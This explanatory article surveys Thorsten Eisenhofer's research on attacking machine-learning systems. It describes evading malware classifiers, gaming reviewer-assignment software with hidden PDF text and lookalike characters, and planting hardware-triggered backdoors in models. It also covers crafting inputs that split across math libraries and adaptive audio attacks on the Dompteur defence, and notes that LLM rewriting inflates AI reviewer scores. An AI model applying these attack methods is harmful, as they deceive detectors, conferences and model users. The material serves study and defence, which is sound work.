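# Thorsten Eisenhofer on the Adversarial Manipulation of Machine-Learning Systems

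## The central claim: attackers target the system, not only the model

Thorsten Eisenhofer is a computer-security researcher with a tenure-track position at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. He studies how attackers manipulate systems that contain machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. He started out in systems security, which deals with everyday software and how people break into it. He took his doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum in 2023, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the Technical University of Berlin and the research institute BIFOLD before joining CISPA.

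The study of attacks on machine learning is called adversarial machine learning. It typically produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output, or one the attacker chose. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2020) recalls a famous example, a 3D-printed turtle that a model mistook for a gun from any angle.

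Eisenhofer argues that research on machine-learning security tends to focus too narrowly on the model. His dissertation, *Security of machine learning systems* (Eisenhofer, 2023), starts from the fact that developers now use models as internal components of larger systems. Each model adds its own weaknesses and so enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or take data from it. Earlier work had made great progress in understanding those weaknesses from the model's side, but he wrote that the threat models in common use do not adequately express what practical attackers know, can do and want. A threat model is a researcher's stated assumptions about those three things, and any claim that a system is secure holds only relative to a threat model. He returned to the point in a March 2026 interview, *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces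 Himself* (Theobald, 2026), saying that researchers often examine models "in isolation", whereas in reality the model belongs to a larger system and "that system is what attackers target".

The evidence for his views is limited to one profile, one dissertation and a body of joint technical papers. The profile is an employer's introduction of a new colleague. Its title claims that models are "rarely the direct target of attacks", but it gives no count of incidents to support this. Up to February 2026, dblp's *Thorsten Eisenhofer*, a page of the computer-science bibliography, lists 17 conference papers and two journal articles, all co-authored. In August 2023 he gave a talk on a paper about fooling the software that assigns submissions to reviewers. The last slide for Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023), in *No more Reviewer #2*, calls decisions based on learning models "inherently insecure",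 but the slides list six names, so the statement cannot be attributed to him alone. The quotations in the press release, BIFOLD's *Adversarial Papers* (2023), all come from the head of the team, Konrad Rieck. The joint papers can establish that an attack through the surrounding system works, but laboratory experiments do not show how often real attackers take that route.

### A program is not a list of numbers

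Eisenhofer's example is detecting malicious software. "In the real world, malware is a program—not a feature vector," he told Theobald. A feature vector is the list of numbers that a model receives in place of the program, and some component has to produce it before the model can classify the program.

Suppose a scanner for phone apps looks at four features and adds up points. An app that contains code for sending text messages gets 2 points, and an app that asks for permission to send them gets 2 more. A well-known advertising library takes 3 points off, and a settings menu takes off 2. The scanner flags every app whose total is zero or higher. A malicious app that secretly sends expensive text messages has the first two features and neither of the others, so it scores 4. An attacker who could write the numbers directly would find three ways to get below zero with only two changes:

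| Version | Sending code | Permission | Library | Menu | Total | As a real app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | sends the messages |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | has no code for sending |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | the phone refuses to send |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | sends the messages |

As numbers, A, B and C are equally good attacks. As apps, A and B are useless to the attacker.

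Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the general form of this difficulty. Real objects such as apps or PDF files make up the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$, and their numerical representations make up the feature space $\mathcal{X}$. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. The model computes a score $h_i(x)$ for every class $i$ and picks the class with the highest. An attacker who wants the class $t$, here "harmless", looks at

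$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x),$$

which is negative exactly when $t$ wins. (The total in the table plays this part.) An attack in the feature space searches for a change $\delta$ that makes $f_t(x+\delta)$ as small as possible, subject to a set of constraints $\Omega$ on which changes count as allowed. One common constraint for software is that the attacker may add features but never remove them. In the example that rule throws out A and B and keeps C, so a feature-space analysis can take in some facts about real programs quite cheaply.

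It cannot cover all of them. For software, $\varphi$ usually has no inverse, so the attacker cannot compute a program from the vector $x + \delta$. The attacker has to change the program and then compute its new vector, and the change often affects more features than intended. If the advertising library also opens network connections, and the scanner adds a point for those, version C scores zero and the scanner flags it after all. Pierazzi and colleagues call such changes side-effect features.

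They also name four things that anyone designing an attack on real objects should specify. The first is which transformations the attacker can carry out automatically. The other three are requirements: the altered object must keep the behaviour that matters, which for malware means that it still does its damage; it must look plausible to a person who inspects it; and the attack must survive processing unrelated to machine learning, such as a tool that strips unused code. Some earlier attacks fail the last requirement. They hid Android malware by adding entries to the app's manifest, a file that declares the app's permissions among other things, but a check for unused permissions is enough to remove those entries.

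The attack is still possible. Pierazzi and colleagues built one that transplants working code from one program into another, and tested it on a dataset of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a version of DREBIN that other researchers had hardened against attack. Making a new evasive app took minutes. But the field had shown little interest in such attacks. By their count, roughly 40 of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in the feature space. This count supports Eisenhofer's diagnosis for the years when he began his research. The paper also shows that others had worked out the central distinction before his dissertation.

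### From the file to the verdict

The translation into numbers is only one place where the rest of the system matters. When a scanner checks an email attachment, the real object is the file, and the attacker can change any byte of it as long as it still runs. A preprocessing component then opens the file, unpacks it and extracts the features. An attacker who knows how that component reads files may be able to build one that it reads differently from how the computer that later runs the program reads it.

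The model then turns the features into a score. If the vendor collected training samples from the internet, an attacker may have planted some of them months earlier. Post-processing converts the score into a verdict, perhaps by comparing it with a threshold and checking a list of trusted publishers. If an attacker can get onto that list, the score no longer matters. The last step is the action, in which the scanner deletes the file or lets it through. An attacker may want the scanner to delete a file, for instance one that a company needs.

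The processor and mathematical libraries beneath the model carry out its arithmetic. Eisenhofer told Theobald that attackers can exploit differences between computers so that an attack triggers on only one particular system. Rieck, a frequent co-author, gave a talk on this layer. Its abstract, KIT's *Attacks on Machine Learning Backends* (2025), mentions inputs for which the same model gives different outputs depending on the library.

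Examining the whole chain is established practice in software security. McGraw (2023) divides a generic machine-learning system into nine components and searches each for risks. He dislikes the name "adversarial machine learning" because it suggests an attacker "doing the hard stuff", when attacking an insecure system may not require this. Schneier goes further and expects that attackers will probably get into most machine-learning systems through ordinary insecure software, however good the papers on mathematical attacks may be. The field reminds him of cryptanalysis in the 1990s. Eisenhofer's position is between this view and the research he criticises. He still wants to attack the model, but with the processing steps included in the attack so that it also works on the real object.

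### How much the attacker controls

His most specific complaint, which he made to Theobald, is that many papers assume attackers "can fully control" the model's input, though they rarely can in real systems. In the phone example, full control would mean typing the four numbers into the model. But the attacker can only submit an app, and the scanner's software produces the numbers.

How much this matters depends on the data. A digital image is already a grid of pixel values, so someone who uploads one comes close to setting the model's input directly. Any further computation in between is often differentiable, in which case, as Pierazzi and colleagues explain, the attacker can trace the desired change back to individual pixels. This is generally not possible with programs. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, accepts attacks on hand-designed features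 only if someone can implement the changes in practice. The criticism is therefore strongest for software and for documents, where Eisenhofer has done some of his own work, and weaker for the image classifiers on which the field developed.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the trained model, while a black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. A white-box attacker can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change with a small change in each input value, and follow them step by step to an adversarial example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers this a powerful research tool but a poor description of attacks on network intrusion detection, software that watches traffic for signs of a break-in. Outsiders do not see a deployed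 detector's gradients, and its operators did not design it to answer outsiders' queries. The paper also cites Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, who observed that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade such a system.

That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random variations of a file, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there. The study assumes that this attacker would otherwise proceed much like one with gradients. It reports no real-world cases of the attack, but anyone who can run a copy of the scanner on their own computer could try it.

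The usual assumptions restrict the attacker too much in one respect. Academic attacks normally have to be imperceptible, as *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out, but real attacks do not. This makes sense for malware in particular, because few people read an app's code before installing it and an attacker can add a lot of harmless material. Pierazzi and colleagues accordingly find limits on the size of the change less relevant for real objects. Eisenhofer's claim in the dissertation that common threat models fail to express practical attackers fits this better than the simpler charge that they exaggerate the danger.

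*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* rates the threat to real systems lower because attackers have to get through the whole pipeline, which makes a successful attack harder. Eisenhofer sees additional places to attack in the same pipeline. The two views are compatible because a preprocessing step can disrupt an attack designed for the model alone and still be vulnerable to a different attack. Which effect is larger will vary by system, and only experiments on whole systems can determine it.

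### What the study of isolated models is good for

Studying a model by itself has advantages, and Eisenhofer's own work draws on them. The definitions are clean, so Pierazzi and colleagues could take the feature-space definitions from earlier work and build their account of real objects on them. Results are also easy to compare, because most research, according to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), counts a network as robust if it still correctly classifies a certain percentage of adversarially altered test inputs. This gives every model a figure that others can try to beat. The same paper says it is unclear how this standard applies to real deployments.

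Assuming a very strong attacker can also be useful. In their study of reviewer assignment, Eisenhofer and colleagues include a white-box attacker to explore the general strengths and limits of their attack. They then turn to a black-box attacker, which is more realistic. Eisenhofer told Theobald that he appreciates "a clean formalism".

The greatest attraction is that a model's security can be proved. *Robust Machine Learning with Tobias Lorenz* (Theobald, 2025) introduces FullCert, a tool from Eisenhofer's own institution that can mathematically prove a model secure against manipulated data, from training to deployment. A proof covers every manipulation within a stated range, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas testing can only show that the attacks somebody tried have failed.

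Whether the proof protects the finished product depends on that range. Write $B(x)$ for the set of vectors around $x$ on which a proof guarantees the right answer, and $R(z)$ for the set of vectors that an attacker can reach by turning the program $z$ into another working program. If all of $R(z)$ lies inside $B(x)$, no rewritten program will fool the model. The phone scanner has a small guarantee of this kind, since no single change to the malicious app's features brings its total below zero. But adding both a library and a menu falls outside the range, so the guarantee does not cover version C. The proof also assumes that preprocessing delivers the correct numbers for the program and that the processor computes the function the researchers analysed. An attacker who can break either assumption does not need to leave $B(x)$.

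## How document processing and hardware open a system to attack

Eisenhofer and his co-authors have shown in experiments that both assumptions can fail. Their attack on preprocessing targets the software that large scientific conferences use to assign reviewers. These conferences receive thousands of submissions, too many to match to experts by hand, so the software compares each submission with the reviewers' own publications. An author who can manipulate that comparison may get a lenient reviewer or avoid one who would spot a flaw in the paper.

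### From a PDF to a list of reviewers

The Toronto Paper Matching System was the usual program for this job at the time of the study. Its code is not public, so Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked Autobid, an open-source program built on the same published design. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had used Autobid in 2017 and 2018.

Autobid extracts the text from the PDF, drops common words such as "the", reduces the others to their stems and counts them. These word counts are the feature vector $x$. A topic model, which is a statistical model of which words tend to occur together, turns the counts into a much shorter vector $\Gamma(x)$ that gives each topic's share of the paper. The program does the same for the archive $A_r$ of papers that reviewer $r$ has written. The score is the dot product of the two topic vectors,

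$$b_{r,x} = \Gamma(A_r) \cdot \Gamma(x),$$

which means multiplying the shares topic by topic and adding up the results. The reviewers with the highest scores get the paper.

Suppose there are only three topics, and a paper is 70% malware, 20% cryptography and 10% privacy. Its author adds enough material on privacy to change the shares to 30%, 20% and 50%:

| Reviewer | Malware | Cryptography | Privacy | Score before | Score after |
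|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

B now ranks above A, although both scores have fallen. More words about malware would have raised both scores and kept A ahead of B. The attacker has to change the ranking, but the scores of reviewers with similar interests tend to rise and fall together.

### Why the attack alternates between words and documents

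The topic model provides no gradients, so the attack tries words typical of the wanted reviewer but not of close rivals, keeps the most promising combinations and extends them. This search takes place in the feature space and produces a list of words to add or remove.

The attacker then has to make those changes in a real paper. Some edits are visible, such as extra references, synonyms, spelling mistakes and generated sentences. Others exploit differences between the text the software extracts and what a person sees. Replacing a letter with a lookalike character stops the software from recognising a word, and a PDF can contain hidden text that the software still extracts.

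As with the phone app, real edits have side effects. A reference added to insert one word also adds its authors' names, the rest of its title and a conference name. The attack therefore recounts the words in the edited document, resumes the search from those counts and repeats the process. With every kind of edit allowed, a single pass succeeded in 77.13% of cases, and repeated passes raised this to 100%. Some side effects helped the attack, for instance when a new reference named a co-author of the wanted reviewer.

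### Results and the character-recognition defence

Eisenhofer and colleagues simulated how papers are assigned to reviewers at the 2022 Symposium on Security and Privacy, using its 165 reviewers and 32 of its accepted papers. Each paper went to five reviewers. The attacker tried to bring in a reviewer ranked sixth to tenth, remove one from the top five, or do both. The researchers chose these small changes in rank because a cryptographer assigned to a paper on an unrelated subject would arouse suspicion.

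The white-box search succeeded in 99.7% of cases and took a median of seven minutes. It changed about 704 words to select a reviewer and 1,032 to reject one, in papers that averaged 7,649 words. But these figures assume the author can hide as much text in the file as the attack needs. With only visible edits and a budget that allowed up to 25 additional real references and 20 spelling mistakes, the success rate was 40.75%. Quadrupling the budget raised it to 67.13%. A dishonest author can pass off a misspelling as an accident but has no innocent explanation for hidden text.

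The black-box attacker knows who is on the committee, downloads their papers, trains substitute models on them and looks for changes that work on every model. The success rate reached 90% for selecting a reviewer and 81% for rejecting one. It hardly mattered whether the attacker had collected the same papers as the conference, since topic models trained twice on identical data already differ considerably. But using eight substitute models instead of one raised the median number of changed words from 1,990 to 7,556, roughly the length of a whole paper. The best black-box results therefore depend on hidden text, since only hidden text allows so many changes.

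Hidden text is also the easiest part of the attack to block. Eisenhofer and colleagues replaced the text extractor with optical character recognition, which works from an image of the page and so picks up roughly what a human reader sees. Hidden text and lookalike characters then failed completely, while the visible edits worked as well as before. Optical character recognition was slower, averaging 56 seconds per paper against 0.14 seconds for the original extractor. Processing 10,000 submissions would take six and a half days on one computer, or less than a day on ten, which is feasible for a large conference.

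Human readers are a weaker safeguard. Twenty-one security researchers each reviewed one paper, and 12 of them received a version manipulated with visible edits or lookalike characters. When asked about manipulation, only one of the 12 thought their paper had likely been manipulated, and for reasons unrelated to the attack. Two of the nine who read an untouched paper were also suspicious. The sample is small, and a third of the participants had never written a review.

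The results are for Autobid and may not carry over exactly to the Toronto system. Real conferences also exclude reviewers with conflicts of interest and limit how many papers each person receives, which the main experiments did not do. A reviewer the attacker wants may therefore be assigned to a competing submission. In a separate simulation with workload limits and up to 1,000 competing papers, the attack still worked, but slightly less well as the competition grew.

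### What conferences use now

Machine-learning conferences have since moved to neural networks that compare titles and abstracts. Many of them run their reviewing on the platform OpenReview, whose guide *how to compute affinity scores* recommends a combination of models called specter2+scincl. SPECTER2 is the successor to SPECTER, which Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) attacked in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*. In preliminary tests, they found similar weaknesses in SPECTER2.

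In these systems, authors type the abstract into a web form and the program ignores the rest of the paper, so text hidden in the PDF has no effect and there is nothing for character recognition to correct. But many conferences let reviewers choose which of their own publications represent them, which gives a reviewer secretly working with the author a second way to attack the system.

Hsieh and colleagues used data from NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference, with 7,900 reviewers and 3,218 papers. They started with reviewers who ranked 101st for a paper. When the reviewer kept only the publication closest to the paper, the reviewer moved into the top five 41% of the time. When the author also worked themes and keywords from that publication into the abstract, and a person checked that the result made sense, the rate was 92% in 25 trials. A fully automatic version reached 93% in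 300 trials, and 67% for reviewers who started at rank 1,001. These reviewers ranked much lower at the start than those in the 2023 study, and the attack did not require manipulating the file. But it needs an accomplice among the reviewers, whereas an author can carry out the earlier attack alone.

In 116 short reviews by 58 researchers, 24.2% of those on manipulated abstracts called the abstract inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6.3% of those on abstracts that a language model had merely paraphrased. None of the reviewers suspected bad intent, but no one had told them to look for it. An odd reviewer assignment is also weak evidence of manipulation, because matching papers to reviewers is unreliable even when everyone is honest. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, 2025) reports error rates of 12% to 30% in easy cases and 36% to 43% in hard ones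 for deciding which of two papers suits a reviewer better.

Conferences had worried mainly about bids, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts led the chairs to rely less on bidding. This gives the other parts of the score more weight, but Hsieh and colleagues show that text matching, which many had assumed was a safe alternative, can also be manipulated. Their attack was less successful when reviewers had to list more publications, or when the score was averaged over all of a reviewer's papers instead of using the closest match. OpenReview has added safeguards in response to their findings. Conferences can also make the assignment partly random, so that a high score no longer guarantees the paper, however the attacker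 obtained it. AAAI, another large AI conference, adopted a randomised method for 2026, mainly to protect against manipulative bids.

Some conferences now let language models write reviews as well. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) cite the 2023 attack as a forerunner of attacks on such reviewers. They had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. This took one request per paper and no hidden instructions. Character recognition would not help here either, because the reviewing model receives the same text as human readers.

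### One model, several functions

The second assumption, that the processor computes the function the researchers analysed, is never strictly true. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics chips, which run most large models, group long sums differently depending on their design.

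*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 100 by 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. The squares of the 10,000 entries should add up to exactly 1, but Nvidia's A100 chip returned about 0.99999994 and its successor, the H100, about 0.99999905.

A neural network consists largely of such sums. Its output therefore depends on the hardware $h$ as well as on the input $x$ and the learned parameters $\theta$, and Möller and colleagues write it as $f_\theta(x; h)$. The hardware rarely matters, because the model picks the class with the highest score. An error in the seventh decimal place changes nothing if "car" leads "truck" by three points, but if the lead is less than a millionth, the model may output "car" on one chip and "truck" on another.

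The hardware-triggered backdoor creates such a near-tie on purpose. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, in this case running on a particular chip. The attacker has to be able to alter the model before the victim uses it, for instance by publishing it on a download site. The attacker first adjusts the model until two classes almost tie for one selected image, then tries small alterations that affect the rounding until the model classifies the image differently on two chips. Some of these alterations only reorder additions, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. A company that tests the image on its development machine gets the right answer, while its production machine gets the wrong one, and the image contains no sign of the attack.

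The experiments covered three image-recognition models and five Nvidia configurations, with 100 randomly chosen images for each pair. The backdoor was impossible for one pair, because those two configurations of the same chip produced results that were identical to the last bit. For all the other pairs, Möller and colleagues report success rates above 94%, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Making the attack work on exactly one configuration was harder, though most success rates still exceeded 90%.

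The attack's main limitation is the number of inputs it can target. Its success rate fell with every additional target image, staying above 50% for up to four, and beyond that the attack became ineffective. An ordinary backdoor responds to any input that carries its trigger, so it would often be more useful to someone who can already tamper with a model. The hardware version suits an attacker who knows the exact input in advance and expects the victim to investigate on a different machine.

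The backdoor is also fragile. Processing several inputs together stopped it in some set-ups and had almost no effect in others. Running the model at lower numerical precision cut the success rate to between 10% and 25%. Slight noise in the input had no effect, but larger amounts quickly disabled the attack. The best remedy was a little further training on clean data. After a single step, the backdoor survived in 5.98% of cases for one model and in under 0.4% for the other two. This training takes little computation, but it is not an option for a company that has to deploy a downloaded model unchanged.

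### Disagreement between software libraries

An attacker can exploit rounding without changing the model. Programs for running neural networks, such as PyTorch, leave the matrix arithmetic to specialised libraries. The common standard for these libraries defines what each operation should compute but not the order of the steps, which affects rounding. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) searched for images that the same model classifies differently depending on the library, and named them Chimera examples.

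The pixels of an ordinary image file are whole numbers, so the attacker cannot adjust them as finely as the rounding errors would require. The search gives each library a different target class, which moves the image towards the boundary between the two classes. In tests of six libraries on small colour photographs, it succeeded for 9% to 18% of images when both libraries ran on ordinary processors. When one of them was Nvidia's library for graphics chips, the rate was 95% to 96%, and it reached 100% on larger photographs. The researchers attribute the gap to a separate implementation of convolution, which involves many additions. On a simpler network without convolutions, Nvidia's library differed much less from the others.

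These figures assume an attacker who knows the model and both libraries. As a defence, Möller and colleagues add a tiny amount of noise to each input, computed from the input and a secret key. The same image always receives the same noise, so the system stays predictable for its owner, but an attacker without the key cannot adjust an input precisely enough. The attack's success rate fell to zero in two of the three settings tested and to 0.69% in the third, with no loss of accuracy. The defence does not remove the differences between the libraries, and Rieck told BIFOLD that this attack surface "cannot be easily eliminated".

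Other researchers had already used rounding errors to defeat mathematical proofs of a model's security, as the 2025 paper points out. A proof can allow for rounding, but it must then cover every chip and library the model will run on.

### Speech: the room and the training data

Eisenhofer's earlier work on speech recognition had already moved the attack away from the model's direct input. Most earlier adversarial recordings worked only as files fed straight into the recogniser, because echoes in a room spoil the changes made to the audio. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, optimised recordings against many simulated rooms, so the attacker did not need to know the real one. Even in the best condition, only 5 of 20 recordings produced exactly the transcription the attacker wanted, and the attacker needed full knowledge of the recogniser. Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues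 (2020), in *VenoMave*, tampered with the training data instead. By altering an average of 0.17% of it, they made the trained system misrecognise a digit in one particular recording in 86.67% of attempts, and in up to 73.33% when they simulated playback in a room. The recording itself was unaltered, so checking incoming audio would not have revealed the attack.

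## What counts as a good defence, and how it is tested

Eisenhofer has also worked on defending speech recognisers. By 2021, attackers could hide commands in parts of a recording that people cannot hear. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) noted that attackers had broken every earlier defence, and gave up on preventing adversarial recordings. An attacker can always replace a recording with the spoken command itself, so a recogniser that obeys speech cannot rule out every attack. The researchers instead tried to make attacks audible, because an attack is much less useful if people nearby notice that something is wrong.

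### Deleting what people cannot hear

Dompteur (French for "tamer") is a modified version of Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser that was common in research at the time. It adds two filters. One keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 hertz, since the human voice lies roughly between 300 and 5,000 and Kaldi otherwise receives everything up to 8,000. The other removes quiet sounds within that band. It splits the recording into short time frames $n$ and frequencies $k$, and compares the level $S(n,k)$ of each piece with the hearing threshold $H(n,k)$, below which a person would not notice it:

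$$M(n,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+\Phi\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Multiplying the recording by the mask $M$ deletes every piece marked 0. The threshold changes from moment to moment because a loud sound drowns out quieter ones close to it in pitch or time. The margin $\Phi$ can make the filter also delete some sounds that a person could hear. For example, if the threshold is 20 decibels and $\Phi$ is 12 decibels, the filter deletes everything up to 32 decibels.

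The team then had to retrain the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech, because ordinary Kaldi relied on sounds that people cannot hear. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words relative to the words spoken, rose from 5.90% on unfiltered speech to 8.74% on filtered speech. The retrained version with $\Phi=0$ had an error rate of 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, so it had learned to ignore most of what the filter removes.

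### An attacker who knows the filters

The existing attack, which hides commands in inaudible sound, failed completely against Dompteur because it put its changes exactly where the filters delete them. That failure was not enough to show that the defence was secure, since a real attacker who learned about the filters would put the changes somewhere else. Eisenhofer and his co-authors therefore built an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Their attacker knows the whole system and computes gradients through both filters. Wherever a filter deletes sound, the attack sets the gradient to zero, so the search concentrates on changes that reach the model.

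They tried to get 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, transcribed as "send secret financial report". For each recording they ran the search with four step sizes and kept the successful result with the quietest added noise. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table compares the energy of the original speech with that of the added noise. Every ten decibels is a factor of ten, and a negative value means the noise has more energy than the speech.

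| Recogniser | Successful attacks out of 50 | Average signal-to-noise ratio | Noise energy as a multiple of speech energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, inaudible attack | 37 | 8.71 dB | 0.13 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB | 0.46 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB | 3.0 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB | 5.2 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB | 36 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – | – |

At $\Phi=0$, the adaptive attack succeeded every time against the same defence that had always stopped the old attack. Stricter filtering stopped it but reduced accuracy. The word error rate rose from 5.55% with the frequency band alone to 7.83% at $\Phi=14$, or from about one word in 18 to one in 13. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommended a margin of at least 12 against an attacker this strong.

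Their headline figure is an average increase in noise of 24.33 decibels, or roughly 270 times more noise energy. It is the difference between the averages for the inaudible attack on Kaldi and the attack on Dompteur at $\Phi=12$, 8.71 − (−15.62). But the Dompteur average comes from only two successful attacks. The comparison at $\Phi=9$, with 27 successes, is more reliable and gives an increase of 15.85 decibels, or about 38 times more energy.

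Most of the defence's effect came from the mask. When the researchers switched it off and narrowed the frequency band, the amount of noise hardly changed, because the attacker moved it into the remaining frequencies. The result at $\Phi=14$ does not rule out a successful attack, since it covers 50 recordings and one search method. Because the mask switches abruptly between 0 and 1, the gradient carries no information about how to push a deleted sound over the threshold, so a different kind of search might find attacks that this one missed.

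Since noise energy is only a rough guide to what people hear, the team recruited 355 people online for a listening test. They rated versions of the same clip of speech, music or birdsong from 0 to 100. The versions included the clean original, a deliberately bad copy, an attack on Kaldi and attacks on Dompteur. Listeners could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from the clean audio and from the attack on Kaldi. The version they heard explained about 77% of the variation in ratings, though the clean and deliberately bad versions must account for part of that. Participants could also compare versions directly, whereas someone at home would hear only one and might blame the noise on a poor connection. The researchers' long-term goal was a stricter standard, under which an attack works only if a listener can make out the hidden command.

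Replacing a PDF's text extractor with character recognition follows the same principle, that a machine should use only the input a person can perceive. It takes more computing time, whereas Dompteur's filters are fast but reduce accuracy. Neither defence stops an attacker who makes perceptible changes, so protection depends on a person noticing them and reacting. Loud noise is more likely to raise suspicion than an extra reference in a paper, but nobody will hear it if the voice assistant is in an empty room.

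### Audio defences since 2021

Dompteur's experiments covered only Kaldi, and research has since moved on to neural recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper and to language models that accept audio. Later attack papers do not always test Dompteur. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) tried four other defences, including MVP-EARS, which compares the transcripts of several recognisers and treats disagreement as a warning. All the attacker's commands still got through, because the attack produces recordings that fool many recognisers at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still lists MVP-EARS among the available defences, alongside compression, smoothing and AI models that clean up the sound.

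Many encouraging results come from attacks that don't account for the defence. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), compressing the audio with EnCodec stopped the attack almost every time, but the attackers had not included EnCodec in their optimisation. The test therefore has the same weakness as testing Dompteur only with the old attack.

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) reports both kinds of test for a defence that varies the numerical precision at which the recogniser runs. In the standard test, the defence combined with another detector separated attacked from clean German recordings almost perfectly. Adaptive attacks then succeeded on every recording, a weakness that the paper attributes to all existing defences. However, the attacks had to become more audible to get past the combined defence, which was roughly the aim of Dompteur.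 *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a new kind of attack that alters the features of speech rather than the sound wave directly. The attack kept error rates high on a small version of Whisper, despite input filtering and training on attacked examples.

### How strong the attacker should be

Eisenhofer criticises many papers for letting attackers fully control a model's input, but this criticism seems to apply to Dompteur as well. The attacker in Dompteur has that control and also knows the model's parameters and training data. Eisenhofer and colleagues even argued that a meaningful test requires giving the attacker complete control over the input.

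An attack paper is meant to show that something can happen in practice, so its attacker needs abilities that a real one could have. A defence paper is meant to show that an attack cannot succeed, or can succeed only with a serious drawback for the attacker, and testing a stronger attacker makes that conclusion safer. If an attacker who feeds files directly into Dompteur still has to add loud noise, one who must play the recording across a room should not do better.

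This resolves most of the apparent inconsistency, but designing for an unrealistically strong attacker can still make a defence sacrifice more accuracy than it needs to. The Dompteur team suspected that a smaller margin would be enough for recordings played through the air, which would preserve more accuracy. Their attacker can also change the recording as much as he likes but cannot touch the training data, which VenoMave attacked. Even a test against the strongest attacker therefore depends on the testers choosing the right part of the system to attack.

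### Proving that a company deleted data

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) used mathematical proofs to defend against an unusual attacker, the company that runs the model. Privacy laws let people demand that a company delete their data. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that data's influence from a model already trained on it. A dishonest company might only pretend to do this, to save computing costs or keep the model's performance. Inspecting the model cannot reveal the deception, because training with and without a particular record can produce identical parameters. The researchers therefore ask the company to prove that it followed an agreed procedure.

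After each update $i$, the company publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of the model, the training set $D_i$ and the list $U_i$ of all deleted records. It also publishes a proof, which users can check without seeing the data, of three facts:

- The company updated the model by the agreed method.
- The training set and the list of deleted records have nothing in common, $D_i \cap U_i = \emptyset$.
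- No record has disappeared from the list, $U_{i-1} \subseteq U_i$.

Suppose the company deletes Anna's record in update 3 and secretly trains on it again in update 7. The record is in $U_3$, and since the list never shrinks, it is also in $U_7$. But $D_7$ and $U_7$ share no records, so the record cannot be in $D_7$. To cheat, the company would have to forge a proof or find two datasets with the same fingerprint. The security theorem shows that any attacker with realistic computing power has practically no chance of success if the underlying cryptography is secure.

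The protocol does not guarantee that Anna's data no longer influences the model. The company could add the same data again under an invented user's name, which Eisenhofer and colleagues explicitly leave out of scope. The protocol also does not force the company to answer customers with the model covered by its proofs. Some fast unlearning methods leave indirect traces of the data, and for these the proof shows only that the company ran the method correctly. Users, or an auditor they trust, also have to check every later update.

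The team measured how long the system takes to run but did not run experiments that attacked it. This kind of certainty takes a lot of computing time. Proving the training of a simple linear model on 100 data points took about four and a half minutes, and a neural network with just four hidden neurons took 24 minutes. Better proof systems would reduce these times, but the models tested were far smaller than a language model.

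### Hiding a prompt in numbers

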